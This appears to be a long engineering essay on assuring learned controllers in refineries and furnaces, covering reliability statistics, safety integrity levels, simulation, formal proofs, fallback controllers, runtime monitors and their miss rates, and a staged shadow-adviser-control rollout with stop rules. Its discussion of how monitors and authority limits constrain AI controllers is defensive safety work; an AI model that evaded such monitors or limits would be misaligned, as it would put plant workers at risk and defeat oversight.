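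The researchers should publish their definitions before they see results. Jang's analysis of the driverless crash data shows why. Operators often tow a driverless car with only slight damage because it can't resume driving by itself. If any tow makes a crash count as severe, the share of severe crashes that involve reversing is about ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, there are no severe reversing crashes. In a refinery, the equivalent mistake would be to count every automatic shutdown as an accident after giving the new controller stricter shutdown rules.

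People who don't know which sites have AI should classify the events, using instrument records where possible because written accounts leave things out. Jang used a language model to read crash reports written by driverless-car operators. According to the recorded points of contact, the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Its answers followed the operators' framing, although it was instructed to use only the points of contact. A panel that reads a plant manager's account of a leak could make the same mistake.

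The study would also need each site's output, operating hours, start-ups and staffing, so that researchers could calculate total harm and harm per tonne. The most useful addition would be a log of target values. In the earlier temperature example, a logged rise of 3 degrees in the target would show that managers had used up the whole gain from halving the standard deviation. Researchers could see this within weeks, without waiting for an accident.

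### Which leading indicators to trust

A leading indicator is useful here only if it rises and falls with the risk of an accident, and continues to do so after the plant adopts AI. The number of demands on a trip, meaning the times it has to act, meets the first condition because the accident rate is proportional to it. If a trip has two demands a year and fails on one in 100, the accident it should prevent will happen about once in 50 years. Halving the demands makes that once in 100 years. But the count covers only that type of accident, and it would be zero for a column without a high-level trip, like the one at Texas City.

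Most other indicators rest on engineering judgement, because outsiders see too little Tier 3 and Tier 4 data to check whether a bad year on an indicator is followed by more accidents.

| Indicator | Evidence that it follows major-accident risk | How it could improve without making the plant safer |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on a trip | Arithmetic, for the accidents that the trip should prevent | Managers raise the trip limit or staff bypass the trip |
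| Failures found in tests of trips and valves | The same arithmetic | Staff test less often |
| Small leaks | They rose before the Texas City explosion, but that is one case | Staff report fewer of them |
| Overdue maintenance | Plausible, but Norway's backlog nearly doubled in 2025 with no change in its leak count | Managers extend the deadlines |
| Unsafe acts caught on camera | None for major accidents | An engineer lowers the software's sensitivity |
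| Injury rate | Evidence against it from Longford, Grangemouth and Texas City | Managers record fewer injuries |

The effect on minor events is a poor guide to the size of the effect on serious ones. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's police-reportable crashes in San Francisco were 35% less frequent than human drivers', while its injury crashes were 76% less frequent. At Amazon's robotic warehouses, minor and severe injuries moved in opposite directions. A fall in small leaks would be encouraging, but it would not be a sound basis for estimating how many explosions had been prevented.

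The pooled study could test the indicators as well as the controllers. Researchers would check whether sites with more trip demands in one year had more leaks in the next, and whether this link was as strong at sites with AI. If it held only at sites without AI, trip demands would be useless for judging the new controllers.

### What each view would need to see

People who expect joint gains would be right if sites with AI produced more and had fewer serious events in total, and if their safety margins were still wider after several years. The evidence would have to show this separately for injuries and for major accidents. A good first year wouldn't be enough, because managers may not yet have raised production targets.

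Those who expect production to use up the gain predict instead that trip demands would fall when the controller started, then climb back as managers raised the targets. If the higher targets fully offset the safety gain, output would be higher and total harm unchanged. Accident counts alone could hardly ever establish this, so the log of target values is the best test of this view. If managers typically used only half of the extra margin, the strong version of the theory would be wrong, but Rasmussen's milder version could still be right.

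The cautious view is a claim about what people know, so a clear result in either direction would refute it for the type of system studied. It would gain support if a large study still left it unclear whether the system did more good than harm, or if results varied so much between sites that the average couldn't predict the result at another site. A clear increase in serious events would also justify removing authority from the controllers that caused it.

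The study might also find that learned controllers make almost no difference to leaks. Showing that the true effect was within about 10% of zero would take roughly 770 events in each group, or about six years of leaks at the American refineries' 2025 rate. The optimists would then have to give up their claim about leaks, and regulators would have less reason to worry about that type of controller as long as the trips stayed independent.

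## How much testing shows that a learned controller is reliable

A pooled study of refineries would take years, and a company has to decide much sooner whether to let a controller move a valve. Testing the controller and counting its failures can support modest claims about its reliability, but the testing needed to support strong claims would take longer than the plant's lifetime.

### Two scales of reliability

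IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions, measures reliability in two ways. For a trip that has to act no more than about once a year, it uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the trip doesn't act when it should. For a function that runs continuously, it uses dangerous failures per hour. The hourly measure applies to a learned controller, while the on-demand measure would usually apply to a learned model that decided when to cut off the feed.

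The standard divides each scale into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table also shows how much failure-free testing it takes to reach each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) |
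| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) |

Ordinary controllers don't need a SIL, but the bands are a useful yardstick for them.

### The rule of three

The amounts of testing come from a short calculation. If a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is

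(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A controller needs a bound of 1 in 100 to enter SIL 2 on the demand scale, so *n* has to be about 300. The same rule applies to hours of operation. A bound of one dangerous failure per million hours requires 3 million hours without one, or about 342 years of running a single unit.

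No problems have been reported with the learned controller at Yokkaichi in four years, or about 35,000 hours. If that means it had no dangerous failures, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is 3/35,000 per hour, or about one failure every 16 months. That is nearly nine times the highest rate allowed in SIL 1. The controller may be far more reliable than this, but four years of operation is too short to show it.

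### One failure, and many similar days

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*. A system that fails once in 300 demands has a bound of 1.6%, which puts it back in SIL 1. It would need about 474 demands with only one failure to enter SIL 2.

Engineers should choose between those two tests in advance. Suppose they plan 300 demands, see one failure and then extend the test to 474. A system that really fails on 1% of demands can now pass in two ways, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

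They will probably also want to fix the fault, which makes it unclear whether the earlier successes still count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the paper's example, software needs 4,602 demands without a failure to justify 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. If it fails once, the total rises to 9,229.

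That advice may not be cautious enough for a learned controller. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Retraining can be a broader change than editing one line of code, because it can alter a model's response to every input. The safest course after retraining is to start counting again, as Koopman recommends after major updates to driverless cars.

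The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true of plant data. Suppose the 300 demands came in 30 batches of ten, with nearly identical conditions within each batch. If the controller handles the first demand in a batch, it will handle the other nine. The engineers effectively have 30 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

If cold weather could make the Yokkaichi controller fail, its four years of operation count as only four trials, one for each winter. The rule of three is too crude at *n* = 4, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the chance of failure in any one winter, so four winters without a failure are consistent with a controller that fails in half of all winters on average.

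In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out the extreme case, where every test in effect repeats the first. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. They also calculated the confidence of an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that results are positively correlated. On the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this doubt, confidence rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long perfect record starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. Their paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none.

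A plant can reduce this problem by varying its trials. Ten start-ups with different feeds and weather may reveal more about a controller than a thousand hours of steady operation.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, over a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

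Butler and Finelli then considered whether finding and fixing bugs could speed this up. Models of this process use the failure rates seen so far to predict the rate after the next fix. They applied one such model to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of debugging. According to the model, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

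Writing several versions of the program and letting them vote does not help either. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when other researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to run the test they were trying to avoid. Two learned controllers that share training data would probably have the same problem, since both would lack examples of the same rare events.

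Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. They considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t* without failing. In their analysis, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion such hours, or have other strong reasons to trust the program.

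Debugging improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

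These papers don't show that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only after many copies had been in service. Nor do the papers rule out modest claims of reliability, and a test of 300 demands is practical. Butler and Finelli reserve the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 3 and above. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

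According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though it acknowledges how difficult it is to show very high reliability that way.

### Four ways to need less testing

Engineers can supplement a test on the plant in several ways, one of which is to use what they already know. Suppose an engineer has good reason to be 90% sure that a protective function practically never fails, and otherwise expects it to fail on 1% of demands. After 75 demands without a failure, the chance that the function has the 1% failure rate falls below 5%. That is a quarter of the 300 demands that the rule of three requires.

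The weak point is the phrase "practically never". If the evidence supports only 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the true rate could be just below 1%. Tests can't distinguish that from a rate of exactly 1%, so in the worst case no number of successful tests would make the engineer more than 90% sure that the rate is below 1%.

Conservative Bayesian inference builds in this pessimism. Assessors state only the probabilities they can justify, such as a 1% chance that the failure rate is below some figure, and the method finds the least favourable beliefs consistent with them. In Salako and Muhammad's example, 4,602 failure-free demands were enough for an assessor who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely. When the assessor stated the same beliefs for only three ranges of failure rate, the requirement rose to 46,861, and one failure raised it to 52,320. The method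 therefore prevents overconfidence, but it saves testing only when the initial evidence is strong. Salako and Muhammad accept that for very high reliability the starting beliefs will strongly influence the answer.

Simulation can supply the test hours instead. A controller that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 12 million decisions in 3 million hours. If a computer can simulate and check each one in a tenth of a second, the whole SIL 2 test takes two weeks. Butler and Finelli noticed this advantage of slow systems but doubted it would help much in practice, because slower systems usually need more computing for each decision and someone has to check whether each answer was right.

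The larger problem is that engineers often train a learned controller on a simulator. If the simulator leaves out the gradual fouling of a cooler, the controller won't learn to handle it, and a test on the same simulator won't reveal the gap. It would be better to test the controller on a separate simulator built by other people, or on one checked against records of real upsets.

Many copies of a controller can also accumulate operating hours faster than one. If 342 identical units ran for a year without a dangerous failure, they would together satisfy the SIL 2 test. However, Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A supplier's success with different controllers is even weaker evidence. By their formula, if a supplier's last *n* projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the next will succeed with probability (*n*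 + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next project would therefore have a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether by proving something about every input in a range. Suppose a tiny network sets a valve opening, in percent, to

20 + 3 × max(0, *L* − 50),

where *L* is the level reading. For any reading from 40 to 60, the opening must lie between 20% and 50%, including readings that nobody has ever tested. A verification program passes such ranges through each layer of a larger network. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, say these methods struggle with networks of the size used in commercial products, but a controller that reads a dozen sensors may be small enough.

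Such a proof covers the network but not the plant around it. The level readings at Texas City were false, so even a valid proof that a controller responds correctly to each reading would not have helped there.

| Method | What it assumes | After retraining | After conditions shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The starting beliefs are justified and the tests resemble real use | Beliefs about the old model may be wrong for the new one | The test record describes the old conditions |
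| Simulation | The simulator reproduces dangerous situations and how often they occur | Engineers can rerun every test | Results mislead until someone updates the simulator |
| Fleet data | The units run the same software in similar plants, and staff report failures | The count starts again | Hours from unchanged sites say little about changed ones |
| Formal verification | The sensors are right and engineers proved the property that matters | A computer has to repeat the proof | The proof still holds for the network, but the plant may respond differently |

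Simulation and proof have a clear advantage for companies that retrain controllers often, because they can repeat both without waiting for the plant. Both still require judgement. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk from June 2025, Strigini observed that intensive and expensive analyses that claim accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

### What a separate trip saves

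Engineers can also arrange the plant so that less depends on the controller. IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants, already takes this approach by limiting the reliability that a company may claim for an ordinary control system. The consultancy Kenexis describes the lowest rate a company may claim as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, roughly the once-in-ten-years limit mentioned earlier.

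The standard also allows analysts to assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten when something else goes wrong. Kenexis adds that they may count the system no more than twice in one accident scenario. If the control system's own failure starts the scenario, that counts as one of the two. A second controller on hot standby doesn't count as an extra safeguard.

These limits may still be too generous for a learned controller. Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would require running the controller for 34 years without a dangerous failure. Companies can assume that rate for conventional controllers because industry has decades of experience with them. A learned controller has no such record, so an analyst should ask for evidence before assuming the same rate.

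An independent trip greatly reduces the testing a controller needs. Suppose a company wants no more than one disaster in 1,000 years. If the controller were the only safeguard, showing that it met this target would take 3,000 years of failure-free running. With a trip that fails on at most one demand in 100, the controller may fail up to once in ten years. Showing that both meet these limits takes 30 years of failure-free running, or one year on 30 identical units, plus 300 successful tests of the trip. The company can then be 95% confident in each limit, and so at least 90% confident that both hold.

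The evidence for the trip also remains valid when the controller is retrained, as long as the trip stays independent of the controller. But the controller's reliability matters too. HSE warns that more control failures can mean more demands on the trip.

### Limits, fallback controllers and monitors

Other devices can stop a bad decision before the trip has to act. The simplest is a hard limit on the controller's output. A few lines of ordinary code could keep a valve between 20% and 70% open and stop it moving more than 2% a minute. Engineers can test that code thoroughly, whatever happens inside the model. A minimum opening would prevent a controller from shutting a column's outlet, as an operator did at Texas City. However, the column will still fill if liquid enters faster than it can leave through a valve 20% open.

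Lui Sha, a computer scientist, developed Simplex, an arrangement that protects against a bad sequence of permitted actions. A complex controller runs the plant as long as conditions stay within a region from which a simple, verified controller could recover. When conditions approach the edge of that region, a switch hands control to the simple controller. The safety argument then depends on the simple controller and the switch, so engineers don't have to show that the complex controller is reliable. The simple controller can be inefficient. On a distillation column, for example, it might waste steam, as long as it keeps the liquid level safe.

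The switch must hand control to the fallback early enough to keep the temperature below the limit. In the earlier example, the process heats up by half a degree a minute after a cooling failure. If the fallback needs five minutes to stop the rise, it must take over at least 2.5 degrees below the limit. That switching point is 3.5 degrees above the original target, and ordinary temperature swings under the learned controller would reach it about 0.02% of the time. If managers raise the target by 3 degrees to increase output, the switching point is only half a degree above the new target, and the temperature will be above it 31% of the time. Managers would soon be tempted to raise the switching point too, so it needs the same protection from changes as a trip setting.

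A monitor can trigger the switch by checking the learned system's behaviour against written rules. Yang and Wang tested one on software that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule was that once the software identified a nearby pedestrian, it should stay at least 80% confident in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, glare or fog, the software broke the safety requirement 31 times without giving any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of those failures.

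That is a good result, but with only 31 cases, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. It gave no false alarms in 100 easy scenes, from which Yang and Wang calculate an upper bound of 3.6% on its false-alarm rate. This is slightly above the 3% given by the rule of three because they used a two-sided interval.

In both missed cases, the software misclassified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor had no rule against that. Yang and Wang suggest adding one, but their version requires the object's true identity, which a monitor in a real car wouldn't have unless another sensor supplied it. Similarly, a monitor in a plant can't detect errors in the controller's readings if those readings are its only data.

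### Commands that are safe only in some states

A 2026 study of language models shows what happens when a safety checker lacks information about the plant. Some companies are experimenting with interfaces that let operators control machines in ordinary language, for example by typing "set machine speed to 100 RPM". That command is safe if the light curtain, a sensor that detects anyone reaching into the machine, is clear, but it could injure someone if the beam is blocked.

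For *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) wrote 15 pairs of cases like this for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair had one command and two machine states, and the right answer was to allow the command in one state and deny it in the other. They asked four language models to decide, first from the text alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's state as well. A model scored a point only if it got both cases in a pair right.

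| Model | Pairs right, text only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the state, both halves of a pair look identical, so a checker that gives consistent answers must get one of them wrong. The three points scored without the state came from models that gave varying answers to the same question. Neither a more capable model nor further testing or training on the text could remove this limit.

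Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a model's failure to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. From the text alone, neither of two models could make this distinction, and one allowed every command while the other denied every command. The model that denied everything was right in 66% of cases and the one that allowed everything in 34%, only because more of the cases were unsafe.

Taukoor and colleagues also tried two commercial-style filters that screen text for harmful content. One flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. The other flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands the researchers had labelled harmless.

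The test was small, and the researchers wrote most of the rules. All four models are small enough for a company to run on its own computers, so larger ones might do better when they have the state. Nobody sent the commands to a real or simulated machine. Even a perfect score would have proved little about reliability, because after 15 successes in 15 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be 18%.

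An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which was inevitable because the same rules had defined the right answers. The result still suggests a sensible division of work, in which a language model interprets the request and a fixed program then checks it against the rules and the current state.

That check can still fail if a sensor is wrong or the state changes after the program reads it. For example, someone may reach through the light curtain a second after the program allows the machine to start. Taukoor and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the controller's own interlocks, which can stop the machine regardless of the language model's or the checker's output.

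## How to document reliability before a learned system takes control

Test results alone don't justify letting a learned system control a plant. Someone also has to explain in writing how those results relate to the plant's hazards, so that others can check the reasoning. Engineers call this document a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

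*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For a furnace, the claim might be that a controller will overheat the tubes no more than once in ten years, and the evidence might include 300 simulated upsets. The argument would explain why those upsets resemble the ones that will occur in operation. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because a folder of test reports looks complete without it.

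Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI. Developers often discover what these models can do only after training them, and suppliers may update them without notice. A furnace controller is an easier case because it can stay fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can calculate whether an output would overheat a tube.

Several of the steps below come from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case while developing a model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error.

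The example is an invented refinery furnace, in which gas burners heat oil from 160°C to 360°C as it flows through steel tubes. Every ten minutes, a learned optimiser chooses new targets for the flow of fuel and oil (the feed). The plant figures and pass marks are also invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

### Function, authority and hazards

The file opens with a one-page statement of what the optimiser is for and what it may change. This optimiser is meant to reduce the fuel burned per tonne of oil. It sends the existing controllers two target values, both within fixed limits. It can't light a burner, start up the furnace, widen its own limits or bypass a trip.

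To pass this step, the control system must accept those two signals from the optimiser and reject every attempt to write any other. Engineers should test this by attempting the writes, because the written statement can differ from the software's real permissions. For example, someone may give the optimiser wide access during installation and forget to remove it.

The next record is a hazard log. Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low, late or missing. Too much fuel relative to the oil overheats the tubes, which can split and feed a fire, while too much relative to the air leaves unburnt gas in the furnace, which can explode.

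The team also has to consider outputs that are wrong but look reasonable. Suppose the sensor at the outlet reads 6 degrees too low. The optimiser adds fuel until the reading returns to 360°C, when the oil is actually at 366°C. The furnace is then supplying 3% more heat than it should, which an operator could easily put down to cold weather. Comparing the fuel burned with the heat that the oil seems to absorb could reveal the error, but if that comparison is only accurate to 5%, the sensor can drift by 10 degrees before anyone can be sure that something is wrong.

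The log passes if the team has considered at least six kinds of error for each target and found, for every potentially fatal hazard, at least one safeguard that shares no sensor with the optimiser. On this furnace, separate thermometers on the tube walls feed an alarm and a trip. Teams often make the mistake of listing only absurd outputs, such as twice the normal fuel, which a simple limit would block.

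### From the plant's risk target to a number for the model

A model's accuracy means little without a required accuracy to compare it with. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive that requirement from a safety target, using the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

The safety analysis allowed the system to miss a sign with a probability of 2 in 10,000. A neural network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

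Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1.

The measured miss rate will differ from the true one by chance, so Pai also calculates how many test images are needed. To keep the error within *ε*, except with probability *δ*, the number is at least

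ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²).

Pai sets the permitted error at half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 and *δ* at one in 1,000, which requires 26,393 independent images.

The system's target is demanding, but the network can miss one image in ten and the system will still meet it. This holds only if the misses are independent, and successive images of the same sign are very similar. If glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the system could miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirement. Engineers must then test the finished system on real sequences.

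Pai's method covers yes-or-no detection but not yet numerical outputs, so it needs adapting for the furnace. One way is to treat each upset, such as a drop in feed or a faulty sensor, as a single trial. The optimiser fails the trial if it sets any targets that would overheat the tubes without another safeguard stepping in. Counting each ten-minute decision separately would repeat the problem with the images, because every decision during an upset may depend on the same bad reading.

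Suppose the company will tolerate one tube fire from this cause in 10,000 years. The trip fails on one demand in 100, and operators fail to act on the separate alarm one time in ten. The optimiser may then cause dangerous overheating once in ten years, because

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

The engineers reserve half of that allowance for failures in normal operation, which leaves one failure in 20 years for upsets. If the furnace has five upsets a year, it will have 100 in that time, so the optimiser must respond dangerously to no more than one upset in 100.

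The record is a calculation sheet with a source for every figure, and it passes if the result is no more than one fire in 10,000 years. People are often tempted to start from the accuracy the model has already achieved and choose assumptions that make it sufficient. The assumed number of upsets is easy to adjust this way. If the furnace really has ten a year, the limit becomes one dangerous response in 200.

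### The operating domain and the data

The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the company claims the optimiser works. For the furnace, engineers define it by the feed rate, the density of the oil, the heating value of the fuel gas, the outdoor temperature and the number of burners lit. It excludes start-ups and shutdowns.

Listing the range of each of the five measurements is not enough, because the furnace may have run with little feed and with unusually rich gas but never with both at once, which is when the tubes are most likely to overheat. Dividing each measurement into low, medium and high gives 243 combinations. Two years of records contain 17,520 hours, an average of 72 per combination, but a furnace spends most of its time in a few combinations and may never enter many of the others.

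The record is a table of permitted combinations. Each combination needs at least 20 hours of data, and the optimiser must hand back control within a minute in each of 30 simulated departures from the domain. Companies that skip the table tend to learn the domain's limits only when the furnace exceeds them.

AMLAS uses four criteria for data: relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance. Imrie and colleagues apply them to simulators, because a controller that learns by trial and error generates most of its own data. The furnace simulator has to give the optimiser the same kind of readings as the plant does, respond to its actions as the real furnace would, and cover the whole domain. Training also has to include rare conditions often enough.

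AMLAS normally produces datasets at this stage. The version for reinforcement learning replaces them with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification. The furnace file adds a report on where the data came from and which sensors were faulty or bypassed when the data was collected.

The data step passes if the simulator predicts tube temperatures to within 5°C 95% of the time in four weeks of records that the developers did not use to train it. The simulator must also reproduce the last ten recorded upsets to the same accuracy. The developers should set aside whole weeks. If they pick individual minutes at random, the minutes just before and after each one will be in the training data, and the simulator will look more accurate than it is.

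Even good records contain little data from near the tubes' limit, where accuracy matters most, because competent operators rarely let the tubes get that close. Engineers can partly fill this gap with physical calculations, and they should mark those results as calculated.

### Testing by people who did not build it

In Imrie and colleagues' method, a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they build the controller. As an example, they trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal in at least 60% of missions without spending more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 random trials and 60.8% of the verification team's 500.

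The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle. The vehicle reached the goal in only 57.6% of trials and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the plans for training and testing needed review.

The difference between 57.6% and 60% could easily be due to chance in 250 trials. But the earlier pass was no more certain, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could plausibly score 60.2% in 1,000 trials. The time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem. It also reveals a weakness in the random trials, which compared the average time with a limit meant for every mission. An average of 15.9 steps can include many missions above 20, just as a furnace with a safe average tube temperature can have one tube that is about to split.

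The example also contains two errors that an independent reader should catch. Its reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so as printed it would give the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. Its formal check swaps the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. Both are probably misprints, since the trained vehicle avoided the obstacle in more than 90% of trials. The same sign error in the furnace's software would train the optimiser to overheat the tubes.

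For the furnace, the verification team draws 300 simulated upsets in the proportions the plant expects. By the rule of three, the optimiser must respond safely to all 300 to show a failure rate below one in 100. It must also run for 60 simulated years in ordinary conditions without causing dangerous overheating. Pai's formula would require about 608,000 upsets if the engineers aimed for a failure rate of 0.5% and again allowed an error of half the gap. The formula uses a higher confidence level and permits some failures, and Pai describes it as pessimistic.

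Sensor faults need their own tests because they may be rare in the random sample. The team makes each important sensor freeze, drift, jump, become noisy, report late or go silent, with 30 variations of each fault. Drift deserves the most attention because the optimiser can follow a slowly drifting reading without making any sudden change. As before, the optimiser passes only if none of its responses is dangerous.

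The records to keep are the verification plan, written in advance, and the full test results. A common mistake is to retrain the optimiser on the upsets it failed, run the same test again and report a perfect score. The old upsets should stay in the test, but only new ones can show that it has learned anything more general.

### Shadow, adviser, then limited control

*Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of AI to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. It recommends introducing a system in stages, from shadow operation to advice and then to controlled execution. It also recommends that companies validate the system against faults and check that it is compatible with existing safety systems. The four uses it examines are reading incident reports, spotting early signs of trouble, managing alarms and watching hazardous areas by camera. None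 of these involves direct control of a process, so a company with a furnace optimiser has to work out the details of the last stage itself.

In shadow operation, the furnace optimiser receives live data for three months and makes about 13,000 proposals while operators run the furnace. The shadow report passes if none of the proposals would have been dangerous and engineers can explain the 100 that differed most from the operators' choices.

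This stage is good at revealing misunderstandings, such as a sensor that the simulator misrepresented, but it can't show that dangerous proposals are rare enough. Even if the proposals were independent, 13,000 safe ones would be consistent with about 12 dangerous ones a year. Close agreement with the operators can also mislead a company, because the optimiser's decisions have not yet affected the furnace.

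For the next three months, the optimiser advises and operators decide whether to enter its targets. The plant at Yokkaichi spent six months at this stage. A high acceptance rate is a poor criterion for ending the stage, because operators will accept nearly everything whether they trust the advice or have stopped reading it.

A more useful test checks the assumption that operators respond to the separate alarm nine times out of ten. On a training simulator, the optimiser gives wrong but plausible advice, and operators from every shift have to respond to the alarm before the tubes overheat. They must succeed in all 30 attempts, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate of no more than one in ten. The adviser report contains these results and the operators' reasons for rejecting advice.

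The optimiser then takes control within narrow limits. For three months it may move each target by up to 2% from the value the operators have approved, and after that by up to 5%. It moves to the wider limit only if it has set no dangerous target and the tubes have spent no more time within 20°C of their temperature limit than in the same months of the previous year. The control report includes a log of every target, so that reviewers can see whether the optimiser is pushing the furnace harder. Managers should not widen the limits early just because fuel savings have appeared.

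Selvam and colleagues propose five indicators: risk reduction, response time, the cost of false alarms, the reliability of safety barriers and the model's learning rate. The furnace's engineers could measure response time and false alarms within months. They would need longer to measure barrier reliability through tests of the trip, and would find it almost impossible to observe a reduction in fire risk on one furnace. If "learning rate" means how quickly the model changes, it should be zero between approved versions.

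### When to stop and when to approve again

Before the optimiser takes control, the company should decide what will end that control. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, proposes rules of this kind for robots. The rules reduce a robot's authority if its current behaviour strays too far from the range its owner approved.

Some of Eide and Holt's triggers, such as a collision or a sudden exit from the operating domain, take effect immediately and don't depend on any other trigger. Eide and Holt reject a rule that waits for several measurements to go wrong together, because it would miss a sudden failure in just one. They also distrust averages, because a robot that averages 0.85 on a test but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60.

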